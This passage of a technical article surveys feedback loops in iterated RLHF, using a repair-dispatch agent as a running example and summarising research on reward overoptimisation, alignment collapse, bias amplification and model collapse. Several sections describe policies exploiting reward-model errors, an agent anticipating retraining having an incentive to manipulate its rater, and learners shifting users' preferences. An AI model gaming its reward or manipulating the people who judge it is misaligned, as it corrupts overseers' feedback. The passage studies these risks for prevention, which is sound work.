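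Slow updates also delay good changes. If the dispatcher's judgment doesn't depend on the agent ($k = 0$) and the company takes on work that needs longer gaps, learners with $\alpha = 1$ adjust fully in two rounds. With $\alpha = 0.1$ they take 17 rounds to get halfway, and the dispatcher has to override schedules in the meantime.

To stop self-reinforcement, the company has to weaken the link between what the agent does and what it is next trained to do. One way is to use more judgments that the agent has not influenced. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that the limit on sensitivity is looser when the data respond only partly to the deployed model. In the example, if half of the judgments come from a dispatcher at a depot that never uses the agent, the target becomes $u + 0.6x$ instead of $u + 1.2x$. The loop then settles at 25 minutes, which is still two and a half times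 what the dispatcher originally wanted.

A KL penalty can also help, depending on its reference policy. Suppose the penalty makes the agent stop halfway between the reference and the reward model's estimate. If the reference is always the original half-hour gap, the loop with $k = 1.2$ settles at 12.5 extra minutes, even though the dispatcher would by then ask for 25. If the company instead resets the reference to the latest policy at every retraining round, the agent moves half of the remaining distance to the estimate each time. This is the same as choosing $\alpha = 0.5$ for the policy, which slows the drift but doesn't limit how far it goes.

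All of this depends on $k$, which the company can estimate by experiment. It could hold the extra gap at zero for one group of dispatchers and at 10 minutes for a similar group, then ask both what gap they would choose. If the second group asks for 6 minutes more than the first, $k$ is 0.6. But the groups need time to adapt. If dispatchers close a tenth of the remaining distance to their eventual standard each week, only 34% of the shift happens in four weeks, and 90% takes 22 weeks. If the true $k$ is 1, a four-week trial would therefore give a falsely reassuring estimate of 0.34.

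## Retraining the reward model on the agent's own outputs

In the loop with two numbers, the reward model was a single estimate that always moved towards what the dispatcher wanted. A real reward model scores many kinds of schedule and learns only from the ones the dispatcher has judged. At each retraining round, the company therefore has to decide which judgments to train on, what to do with the old reward models, and whether to train the next policy from the last one or from the original.

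### Overoptimisation against a fixed reward model

The case for retraining is that the policy can otherwise keep exploiting the reward model's errors. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy exploited this until training collapsed.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how such failures develop. Human judgments would have cost too much, so a large reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people, and its scores counted as the truth. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its judgments, trained policies against the smaller models, and then checked the policies with the large one. True quality first rose and then fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the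 true score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so true quality held up for longer. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

The same formula gives a prediction about retraining. If $k$ rounds share the distance $d$ equally, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same throughout, each round contributes $R(d/k)$ and the total is

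$$k\,R(d/k) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, for example, covering a distance of 6 in one round gives a true score of 1.2. Splitting the same distance over two rounds adds 4.2 to the score, a third round adds another 2.4, and a fourth adds 1.7. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail once rounds became very short, and they left the prediction for others to test.

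### Four rounds with a simulated rater

Wolf and colleagues studied retraining directly. Their rater was also a reward model, with 7 billion parameters, and the policy was a 410-million-parameter language model. The reward models that learned from the rater had 70 million parameters, or 160 million in some runs. In each of four rounds, the rater compared pairs of the current policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. The researchers then trained a new reward model and ran 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning against it. The KL penalty was only 0.0001, which did little to prevent overoptimisation. They ran each set-up with eight random seeds, except one that their budget limited to four.

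They varied three choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Which comparisons to train on | The latest round's, all rounds' together, or a mixture of rounds no larger than one round |
| Which reward to optimise | The latest reward model's score, the average or lowest score from all the models so far, or the score of one model with their averaged parameters |
| Where the policy starts | The base policy (as it stood before any reinforcement learning), the last round's policy, or a point between earlier policies |

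In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the base passed about 200. By the fourth round, the true scores of policies restarted from the base stayed above zero at the same divergence, whichever comparisons the researchers had kept. The gap between learned and true scores narrowed with each round, but most of the improvement came in the first three. Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds in every set-up.

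Average scores don't show the whole problem, because training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions of learned and true scores. In every round, the two diverged again for the policies furthest from the base.

#### Which comparisons to keep

Keeping the comparisons from every round worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. A mixture of old and new comparisons, limited to the size of one round, did only slightly better than the latest round alone. That mixture includes old behaviour but no extra data, so most of the benefit of keeping everything seems to come from having more comparisons. This would fit the threshold that Gao and colleagues found, since one round supplied 1,000 comparisons and four rounds supplied 4,000. A company that cannot keep its old comparisons might recover much of the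 benefit by collecting more new ones.

The simulated rater's preferences were fixed, so its old judgments never went out of date. Dispatchers can change their minds, so a company that keeps all its old pairs should show the dispatcher a sample of them again each round and replace the labels where the answers have changed for a good reason.

#### How to combine reward models

When the models were small, averaging the scores or parameters of reward models from different rounds did not clearly improve on using the latest reward model alone. With 160 million parameters, however, using either the average or the lowest score nearly matched the results of keeping all the data by the fourth round. Combining scores requires running every old reward model on every output, so it takes more compute each round. Keeping all the comparisons also takes more compute each round, but only when training the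 reward model, not at every step of policy training.

#### Where to restart the policy

Restarting from the base policy was the safest option. When the researchers instead continued from the last round's policy, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average true score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Policies trained on the same kind of data but restarted from the base improved every time. Wolf and colleagues think the continued policy failed because it lost randomness during prolonged training. A policy that gives nearly the same answer every time leaves the training algorithm few alternatives to reinforce.

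Starting from a point between earlier policies gave steady improvement on average, and more with the larger reward model, but runs that had overoptimised badly did not recover. Restarting from the base also has a drawback, because it discards the previous round's policy training and limits each policy to what a single round can achieve.

The formula from Gao and colleagues assumes that distances add up from round to round, which requires each policy to continue from the last. That option failed for Wolf and colleagues, but they ran the full 6,000 steps in every round, long enough to overshoot. Under the formula, each round gets shorter as the number of rounds grows. Continuing from the last policy may therefore still work if training stops early in each round.

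Restarting also keeps the reference policy for the KL penalty fixed. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) study what happens when the reference changes between rounds, for methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Suppose the dispatcher prefers schedule A to schedule B 60% of the time. The agent starts out proposing them equally often, and after one round of training it proposes A 62% of the time. If the original policy remains the reference, the next round also ends at 62%. If each new policy becomes the reference, every round multiplies the odds that the agent proposes A by 1.65. After ten rounds it proposes A 99.3% of the time, although the dispatcher still prefers B 40% of the time.

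The researchers prove that this kind of collapse can happen when preferences follow a consistent order. When preferences form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the policy can instead oscillate without settling. Both problems arise when updates are aggressive and most comparisons come from the latest policy. The researchers also give settings that guarantee stability.

### How retraining can preserve an error

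Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, are more pessimistic about retraining. They use "alignment collapse" for a loop in which the policy exploits the reward model's blind spots and retraining on the resulting data reinforces the errors. People's judgments of the exploited outputs may fail to correct the reward model, as they ought to, because by the time retraining corrects one overestimate, the policy has moved on to behaviour that the reward model has never seen.

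Another explanation is that the necessary evidence never arrives. A small version of a case that Gauthier and colleagues analyse shows how. Describe a schedule by two numbers, the slack it leaves between visits ($y_1$) and the attention it pays to spare parts ($y_2$), both measured from the company's usual practice. The true value is 10 when both equal 2, and it falls with distance from that point:

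$$U(y) = 10\,e^{-0.3\,[(y_1-2)^2 + (y_2-2)^2]}$$

The reward model can only compute a weighted sum, $w_1y_1 + w_2y_2$. It starts with a small positive weight on slack and none on parts. A penalty of $0.1\,(y_1^2 + y_2^2)$ for departing from usual practice stands in for the KL penalty.

1. The policy chooses the schedule with the highest score after subtracting the cost, which is $y_1 = 5w_1$ and $y_2 = 5w_2$. Since $w_2$ is zero, the schedule pays no extra attention to parts.
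2. The reward model learns the true value of that schedule and adjusts each weight in proportion to its error multiplied by the matching $y$.
3. Since $y_2$ is zero, the adjustment to $w_2$ is zero too, and the next schedule ignores parts again.

With small updates, the loop settles on a schedule with about 3.2 units of slack and a true value of 2.0. The best schedule is worth 10, and even the best one that ignores parts is worth 3.0. The reward model scores the final schedule at exactly 2.0. It makes no error on anything the agent does, so checking it on current behaviour would reveal no problem, and retraining it further would change nothing.

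This reward model is stable in Perdomo and colleagues' sense, but it is again far from optimal. Wolf and colleagues point out that iterated RLHF fits that framework, but that the convergence guarantee generally doesn't apply, because a small change in the reward model can greatly change the policy trained on it.

The example depends on a policy that always makes its best choice and never experiments. If the policy occasionally varied its attention to parts, the reward model's training data would include cases where more attention raised the value, and $w_2$ would start to grow.

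### Adding the next reward model to the policy's gradient

Gauthier and colleagues treat retraining as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy is the leader because its outputs determine which data people judge, and the reward model is the follower because it is fit to those judgments.

Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters and $\phi$ the reward model's. $J(\theta, \phi)$ is the policy's expected score minus its KL penalty, and $\phi^*(\theta)$ is the reward model that retraining on the policy's outputs would produce. After retraining, the policy's score is

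$$F(\theta) = J(\theta, \phi^*(\theta))$$

The chain rule splits its gradient in two:

$$\frac{dF}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}$$

Ordinary training uses only the term $\partial J/\partial\theta$, which measures how changing the policy affects its score under the current reward model. The other term measures how changing the policy's outputs would affect its score by altering the next reward model. Gauthier and colleagues call this the parameter-steering term. Their method, foresighted policy optimisation, adds an approximation of it to ordinary training.

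The exact term requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter of the reward model. The simpler approximation measures how training the reward model on one output would change that output's score.

1. The output $y$ has a score $r(y)$ and a true value $U(y)$. Training reduces the squared error $\tfrac12\,(r(y) - U(y))^2$.
2. One training step of size $\eta$ changes the parameters by $-\eta\,(r(y) - U(y))\,\nabla r(y)$, where $\nabla r(y)$ lists how strongly the score responds to each parameter.
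3. A small change in the parameters changes the score by approximately its dot product with $\nabla r(y)$, which gives

$$\Delta r(y) \approx -\eta\,(r(y) - U(y))\,\lVert \nabla r(y) \rVert^2$$

An inflated score will fall and a score that is too low will rise. The correction adds this expected change to the reward in advance, with a chosen strength $\gamma$ in place of the step size:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}(y) = r(y) - \gamma\,(r(y) - U(y))\,\lVert \nabla r(y) \rVert^2$$

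Suppose a tight schedule scores 8 but is worth 5, while a roomy one scores 7 and is worth 7.5. If $\lVert \nabla r \rVert^2$ is 2 for both and $\gamma$ is 0.25, their corrected rewards are 6.5 and 7.25. The roomy schedule now has the higher reward, so training moves the policy toward it without another round of retraining the reward model.

$U$ is unknown, since a company that knew the true value of every schedule wouldn't need a reward model. Gauthier and colleagues therefore estimate the correction from the change in an output's score between the last two reward models, $r_t(y) - r_{t-1}(y)$. If the latest retraining lowered the score of tight schedules, they assume the score is still too high and subtract a further amount. They derive a similar estimate for reward models trained on comparisons.

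### Tests of the correction

In a simulation, the policy chose a point described by ten numbers, and the true value peaked at a single target. The reward model was a neural network with two layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy took 15 training steps and the reward model received five new examples. The reward model trained on only the latest 50 examples. Under ordinary training, the policy approached the target and then drifted away, but with the correction it came close to the target. The result held across five random seeds.

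This version of the correction used the true value of every output, whereas the ordinary policy received information about those values only through a faulty reward model. The simulation shows that the correction can prevent collapse when the true values are known, but it does not separate the benefit of foresight from that of the extra information.

The language-model test included a version without this advantage. The policy, Meta's small Llama-3.2-1B model, wrote eight short answers to each of 500 prompts, and training reinforced the highest-scoring one, with or without the correction. A frozen copy of the same model supplied the "true" preferences. Another language model judged the trained policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

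| Comparison with ordinary training | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using true preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Correction estimated from successive reward models | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The estimated correction is the one a company could use, but the evidence for it is weak. It leads by 41 questions out of 817. If the two policies were equally good, a lead at least that large would appear 2.9% of the time, or 5.7% counting leads in either direction. These figures account only for chance differences between questions. The researchers trained with a single random seed, so another run could have come out differently. The estimate itself was fairly accurate, though, correctly indicating whether the reward model was overconfident or underconfident in about 93% of cases.

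The result with true preferences is statistically much stronger but harder to interpret. The frozen model rated each answer by how likely it was to write that answer itself. A correction based on those ratings pulls the policy back towards the original model, much as a KL penalty does, which may explain some of the gain in truthfulness. The researchers compared the three trained policies only with one another, so the win rates don't show whether the correction improved on the original model or only prevented damage.

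### Why retraining helped in one experiment and failed in the other

The two papers reach different conclusions partly because they retrain in very different ways:

| | Best set-up in Wolf and colleagues | Main simulation in Gauthier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 4 | 4,000 |
| New judgments per round | 1,000 | 5 |
| Data kept | Everything | The latest 50 examples, or ten rounds |
| Start of each round | Base policy | Last round's policy |
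| Reward model | 70 million parameters or more | Two layers of 32 units |

In further runs, Gauthier and colleagues enlarged the reward model to two layers of 256 units, and the collapse largely disappeared under ordinary training. Keeping the full history also allowed the ordinary policy to approach the target, even with the small reward model. Keeping only 500 examples or 100 rounds did not reliably help.

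Gauthier and colleagues conclude that collapse is particularly likely when the reward model is too small to represent the true values. That fits the scheduling example, where the weighted sum could never have represented a peak. But in the simulation, the small network guided the policy well once it had all the data, so much of its trouble seems to have come from forgetting. With only ten rounds of examples, the network could lose what it had learned about an old mistake, and the policy could repeat it.

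The evidence on restarts comes from Wolf and colleagues, because Gauthier and colleagues did not test them. After a restart, each new policy starts from ordinary behaviour and has to find the new reward model's errors, whereas a policy that continues from the last round starts with the behaviour that exploited the old reward model. Restarting does not make the reward model more accurate.

For the repair company, these results suggest keeping the old judgments, restarting from the base policy and trying a larger reward model before adding a correction that needs tuning. These measures can still be slow. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) kept all the data and restarted every time, yet a bias that came with better answers faded only in the fifth round, and quality fell somewhat. All these experiments used simulated raters and fairly small models, so they are better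 evidence about which choices matter than about how many rounds a real system needs.

### Whether a policy should anticipate retraining

A policy that takes retraining into account gains less from exploiting an error in the reward model, because people will see the result and the next reward model will score it lower. This argument for foresight assumes that people's judgments stay truthful. In the derivation above, $U(y)$ is fixed, and the policy cannot change what an output is worth or how people judge it.

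The assumption fails for a dispatcher who dislikes tight schedules at first but comes to like them. A policy that optimizes only for the current reward model proposes roomy schedules, whereas one that anticipates retraining can propose tight ones and accept low scores until the dispatcher's taste changes. The learning process is then riggable, and the policy that anticipates retraining has an incentive to rig it.

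The term $d\phi^*/d\theta$ then combines the policy's influence on which outputs people judge with its influence on how they judge them. Accounting for the first influence can correct the reward model's errors, but accounting for the second rewards manipulation. The gradient adds the two together, so it favors a higher future score however the policy obtains it.

Exact foresight has some risk even if the dispatcher's standards never change. The full steering term rewards the policy for raising the next reward model's scores across all the policy's outputs, whether or not those scores are accurate. If a reward model generalises too broadly, the policy could gain by producing a few excellent schedules that also raise the scores of mediocre ones. The approximation used in the experiments avoids much of this risk because it includes only how training on an output would change that output's own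 score.

The version that needs no true values has a different weakness. It treats any rise in a score as evidence that the score had been too low. If the score for tight schedules rises from 5 to 6 because the dispatcher is getting used to them, a correction with $\gamma = 1$ raises their reward to 7. The policy then proposes more of them, the dispatcher adapts faster, and the next rise adds another bonus. The correction would speed up a loop that is already reinforcing itself.

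Gao and colleagues did not expect their models to be capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model, and they warned that their curves might not hold for models that were. The experiments by Gauthier and colleagues don't test this danger either, because their true preferences came from a fixed formula or a frozen model, which no policy could influence.

### Incentives that a short-sighted algorithm hides

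If foresight is risky, a designer might prefer a policy that ignores the future. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, show that such a policy is harder to guarantee than it seems. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future data. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive to cause such a shift present if the shift would improve performance. The incentive is revealed if the algorithm would learn to exploit it, given enough capacity and training, and hidden otherwise. It is pursued if the algorithm actually exploits it. A short-sighted training method can hide an incentive without removing it, and a change elsewhere in the system may reveal it.

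One of two very simple tests checks whether an algorithm will accept a worse prediction now to make a later one easier. The algorithm predicts two random quantities whose average is zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removes the variation in the other at the next step, which makes it easier to predict.

In the other test, an agent repeatedly plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating at the current step but lowers the next step's reward by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the agent's objective to the current step's reward alone, so it was supposed to defect. Cooperation would suggest that it had started giving up immediate reward to improve its own future conditions.

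Ordinary short-sighted algorithms almost always behaved as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best, randomly adjusting settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often failed both tests, although the reward and the basic learning rule had not changed. A learner that happened to cooperate ended up in better conditions, so it scored higher and was copied. Selection therefore favored actions with later benefits, even though no individual learner had to look ahead. Shorter intervals between selections made failure more likely.

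Even without this outer loop, a short-sighted version of Q-learning kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. An agent that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago, so cooperation coincides with good conditions in its records. The algorithm wrongly attributes the benefit of the earlier move to the current one.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender in which showing an article makes a user more interested in its topic, and users who dislike what they see come back less often. Adding population-based training made the recommender's predictions accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. Some shift was inevitable in the simulation, but population-based training increased it. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, this increase appeared only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that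 only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive.

The researchers tried context swapping as a remedy. It rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that each one inherits conditions that another created. Cooperation no longer gives a learner an advantage over its competitors. Context swapping brought behaviour close to normal in both tests, apart from some runs with small populations and very frequent selection, but it did not work well in the recommender simulation.

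The repair company could create the same kind of outer loop by accident. Suppose it runs a different version of the agent at each of ten depots and, every quarter, copies the version with the highest dispatcher approval to the others. Each version trains against a frozen reward model, so nothing in its own training rewards it for changing a dispatcher. But if a version proposes tight schedules from the first week, its dispatcher may be more tolerant of them by the end of the quarter. That version then wins the comparison, and the company copies it to the other depots. Engineers who repeatedly keep whichever version gets the best user ratings run a similar process by hand.

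Rotating the versions between depots would weaken this effect, but the recommender result is a reason not to rely on rotation. The company could instead ask dispatchers who have worked with none of the versions to compare them. These dispatchers could also supply the true values for the correction that Gauthier and colleagues propose. If the training treats those values as fixed, the policy loses reward for exploiting an inflated score and gains nothing by influencing the dispatcher it works with.

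## Preventing amplified bias and loss of variety

Dispatchers who have never worked with the agent can give judgments that it hasn't influenced, but they still judge only the schedules it produces. If its best schedules happen to share an irrelevant feature, training on honest judgments will make that feature more common as it improves the schedules. The schedules can also become more and more alike, however fair the judgments are.

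### How a trait spreads

Suppose that a share $p$ of the agent's schedules visit customers in the city centre first. The company draws two schedules at random, the dispatcher picks one, and the agent learns to reproduce the winners. Both schedules have the trait with probability $p^2$, and then the winner has it too. Only one has it with probability $2p(1-p)$, and that one wins with probability $w$. The share in the next round is therefore

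$$p' = p^2 + 2p(1-p)\,w$$

With $w = 0.9$, the share rises from 20% to 33%, 50% and 70% in three rounds, and it passes 99% in the sixth. The change per round is $(2w-1)\,p(1-p)$, so a smaller advantage produces the same rise more slowly. With $w = 0.55$, the trait takes about 28 rounds to go from 20% to 80%. The dispatcher may not care about the city centre at all, because $w$ only measures how often schedules with the trait win.

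With $w = 0.5$ the trait has no advantage, but chance still reduces variety. Each round keeps only $N$ winners, and the share of them with the trait will differ a little from $p$. One measure of variety is the probability that two random schedules differ in the trait, $2p(1-p)$. On average, each round multiplies it by $1 - 1/N$. Half the variety disappears in about 14 rounds with 20 winners, and in about 138 rounds with 200. Eventually every schedule has the trait or none does. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that each alternative's chance of taking over equals its original share. A trait in 20% of schedules would therefore have a one in five chance of becoming universal, despite being no better than the alternative.

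### A bias that comes with better answers

Hahm and colleagues showed that raters can spread a trait they don't want. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model to give two kinds of answer when a prompt contained the phrase "can you". One kind was accurate and safe but kept mentioning AI, whatever the subject. The other didn't mention AI and told the user to do harmful things.

They then put this model through ordinary RLHF. Another language model, GPT-4.1, ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers formed a comparison. At the start of reinforcement learning, 19% of the model's answers to test prompts mentioned AI, and by the end nearly all did. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, had the same result.

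When two answers had similar content, the rater, GPT-4.1, preferred the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. But the model's good answers were the ones that contained the word, so only the winner mentioned AI in 41.21% of the comparisons, and only the loser did in 0.12%. Twenty people who judged answers to 1,000 of the prompts produced the same pattern, with only the winner mentioning AI in 36.05% of comparisons and only the loser in 1.31%.

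The reward model trained on GPT-4.1's labels then learned a preference for the keyword that GPT-4.1 didn't have. Hahm and colleagues tested it on 1,000 new pairs of answers with similar content, and it scored the answer with the keyword higher in 76.9% of them. Answers with the keyword averaged 5.84 and those without it averaged 5.23, a gap that corresponds to a 65% preference for the keyword under the Bradley–Terry formula.

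The researchers confirmed the cause by training versions of the starting model in which the two kinds of answer differed less in quality. They used a simpler form of optimisation, which generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. When the answers that mentioned AI were only slightly better, choosing from 16 answers raised their share from 11.0% to 33.2%, but when quality was about equal, the share didn't rise.

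A fair reward model isn't enough to prevent this. Hahm and colleagues tried four reward models from other developers, all of which preferred answers without the keyword when content was similar. Choosing the highest-scoring answer still spread the keyword, because the policy rarely wrote a good answer without it. The biased reward model could also do harm by itself. After training against it, two ordinary models with no link between quality and the keyword mentioned AI more often. The rate rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. The company would therefore have to check both the reward model and the range of good outputs that the policy can produce.

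Three reward-model designs meant to resist misleading features did not solve the problem. One of them, WARM, averages the parameters of several reward models. The policy trained with it beat the starting model over 90% of the time, but every answer mentioned AI. Policies trained with the other two, InfoRM and RRM, mentioned AI in at most 59% and 67% of answers, but won only 64% and 70% of comparisons with the starting model. Repeated retraining also reduced the bias but lowered quality.

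Hahm and colleagues built the starting model to have this correlation, and its bad answers were so bad that raters could hardly prefer them. The experiment shows what RLHF does with such a correlation, but not how often ordinary training creates one. Milder cases have appeared by accident, such as the summaries that became accurate by copying and the chatbot that learned to say goodbye. The correlation doesn't have to be common in the data. When 5% of the comparisons had the pattern and the rest came from an ordinary dataset, the keyword spread about as much as with the original comparisons.

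### Models that exaggerate the majority

Some models exaggerate whatever is most common in their training data, even when nobody has expressed a preference for it. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) gives the example of photographs of healthcare workers that don't show whether each person is a doctor or a nurse. Two thirds of the labels are "nurse", so a model maximizes its accuracy by always answering "nurse". If it labels an equal number of new photographs and these are added to the dataset, the share of nurses rises from 67% to 83%. A model that answers "nurse" at random two thirds of the time keeps the share at 67%, but its accuracy is 56% instead of 67%.

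They prove a limit on how far such a bias can grow. Suppose each round adds $m$ examples labelled by people and $k$ labelled by the current model. Let $\delta$ be the most by which a newly trained model's bias differs from that of its training data. If $\delta$ doesn't increase as the dataset grows, the total bias added over any number of rounds is at most

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

The limit is $2\delta$ if the model supplies half of the new labels and $5\delta$ if it supplies 80%. A model that reproduces the proportions in its data has a small $\delta$, so it can supply many labels safely.

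$\delta$ was small for an image classifier trained on a dataset in which half the pictures were of dogs. When the model supplied 80% of new labels, the share of its predictions that were dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points in 90 rounds. But the predictions of a second model, which labelled people in photographs, were more skewed than the data from the start. In activities where 70% of the people were women, its first version predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds this had reached 97%, or 95% when people supplied half the new labels. In activities with mostly men, the share of "male" predictions rose.

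How a language model chooses words also matters. Taori and Hashimoto fine-tuned a small model to complete sentences and counted quotation marks, which were common in its repetitive outputs. With beam search, which looks for the most probable text, the average rose from 2.5 marks per output to 5.7. With sampling, which draws words according to their probabilities but leaves out the least likely ones, it rose only from 0.4 to 0.6.

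The researchers stabilised beam search by training the model five times as long, until it overfitted its data and behaved more like a sampler. The final average was then 0.8 marks, but the text became less coherent and the rate of memorised text rose from 11% to 25%.

### Training on generated data

Sampling evenly still allows variety to be lost slowly by chance. Shumailov and colleagues use the term "model collapse" for the degradation that follows when each generation of a model trains on the outputs of the last. Rare cases disappear first, and later the outputs barely resemble the original data and often vary much less. For data that follow a bell curve, they prove that the estimated spread eventually shrinks to zero if every generation learns from a sample of the same size.

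They also fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text and trained each later generation on text from the one before. The models got worse at predicting the original text, but only slightly when every generation kept a random 10% of the original data. The researchers generated the text with beam search, the less stable method in Taori and Hashimoto's test, so the models may have deteriorated faster than they would have with sampling.

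Their experiments mostly discarded old data, but developers often keep it. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested whether it matters if each generation's outputs replace the earlier data or are added to it. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. Predictions got steadily worse when the outputs replaced the earlier data, but stayed as good or improved when they were added to it. The larger amount of data only partly explained the difference, because predictions still got worse, though more slowly, when a dataset of only generated text grew at the same rate.

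In linear models, replacing the data at each generation adds the same amount of error each time, so the total grows without limit. When data accumulate instead, generation $i$ makes up only about $1/i$ of the training set and adds error proportional to $1/i^2$. The total then stays below 1.65 times the first generation's error, however many generations there are. Some variety can still be lost when error is bounded. In a test with images of faces, accumulation preserved major differences such as gender, but details such as glasses disappeared.

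*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) is more pessimistic, concluding that mixing in real data generally doesn't prevent collapse unless the generated share shrinks towards zero. Its disagreement with Gerstgrasser and colleagues is partly about what counts as collapse. It compares a mixed dataset with an equally large one that is entirely real, whereas they ask whether the error keeps growing. Both could be right about a company whose tenth model is no worse than its third but would have been better with more human data. *Position* (2025), a paper about the meaning of "model collapse", adds that some published conditions on the share of real data are sufficient but not necessary. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation works under standard statistical assumptions even as the real share approaches zero. It also constructs artificial cases where those assumptions don't hold and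 collapse happens arbitrarily fast.

### When people choose which outputs survive

These studies use every generated output, or a random sample. In a feedback loop, people's choices determine which outputs the next model learns from. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies image generators that offer several pictures and later train on the ones users picked. The paper proves that, if users choose according to a fixed reward, the average reward rises to the highest level the first model could reach and the variation in reward falls to zero.

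When users choose from a very large number of pictures, each round multiplies a picture's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its reward. After $t$ rounds, the result is the same as a single run of RLHF with a KL penalty of strength $\beta = 1/t$, although nobody has trained a reward model or chosen a penalty. Ten rounds therefore correspond to $\beta = 0.1$ and a hundred rounds to $\beta = 0.01$.

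In one experiment, Ferbach and colleagues kept the pictures that a classifier recognised most confidently. The classifier was more confident about some of the ten subjects than others, and their proportions became increasingly unequal, although the rule didn't explicitly favour any subject. When real pictures made up two thirds of the training data, the proportions stayed roughly even and the reward still rose somewhat.

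The guarantee that the model stays close to the reference data holds only if the chosen outputs make up less than $1/K$ of the training data, where $K$ is the number of options that users choose from. With four options, more than three quarters of the data would have to come from the reference set. The guarantee also depends on how users choose. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data did not protect against malicious choices.

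### Where trained language models lose variety

RLHF can exaggerate a majority preference in a single round. Suppose that 60% of dispatchers prefer schedule A and 40% prefer B, and that the reference policy proposes them equally often. If the reward model fits these choices exactly, the best policy proposes A 60% of the time at $\beta = 1$, but 98% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) notes that developers typically choose $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1 for RLHF and DPO.

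But preference training isn't always where most of the variety disappears. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, a family of language models whose developers publish a version from every stage of training. The Think models reason step by step before answering, while the Instruct models answer directly. Both go through supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers), then DPO, then reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. The researchers generated 16 answers to each prompt, on 15 tasks, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

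| Model | Change in fine-tuning | Change in DPO | Change in reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |

Think lost most of the original model's variety before preference training began, probably because its example answers came from only two other models. Instruct's examples came from more sources, which left more variety for DPO to remove. Models that went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the original model's variety. Asking Think to answer without its reasoning didn't restore the variety, so a user can't recover it just by changing the format.

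Some of the lost variety is an improvement, because training removes wrong answers, which can differ in many ways. To exclude this effect, Karouzos and colleagues also compared only the correct answers. They found that 38% of the loss remained on a set of short programming problems and 83% on instructions with strict requirements. In story writing, the original model's 16 outputs contained the equivalent of 6.9 different stories, while those of Think and Instruct contained about 2.6. Yet a language model acting as judge preferred their stories to the original model's more than 97% of the time. A company that looked only at such win rates would miss the loss of variety.

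Low variety by default might not matter if the agent could still produce the alternatives on request. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested whether it can, using everyday decisions on which people with different cultural values reasonably disagree, such as whether to put the individual or the group first. The researchers trained three language models towards one side at a time, using supervised fine-tuning on all three and DPO or RLHF on some.

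With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly every new question. As training went on, they also became worse at taking the other side when explicitly told to. A weaker penalty for leaving the original policy increased this loss in both DPO and RLHF. In most failures, the models could no longer recognise which answer matched the requested view; they seldom refused. Extra training on recognition alone restored much of the lost ability and left the default mostly unchanged.

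The training signal was deliberately one-sided, so these results don't describe any particular product. But they matter for a loop that collects its own data, because if the agent can no longer make a roomy schedule when a dispatcher asks for one, the next reward model will have none to learn from.

### Lock-in between models and users

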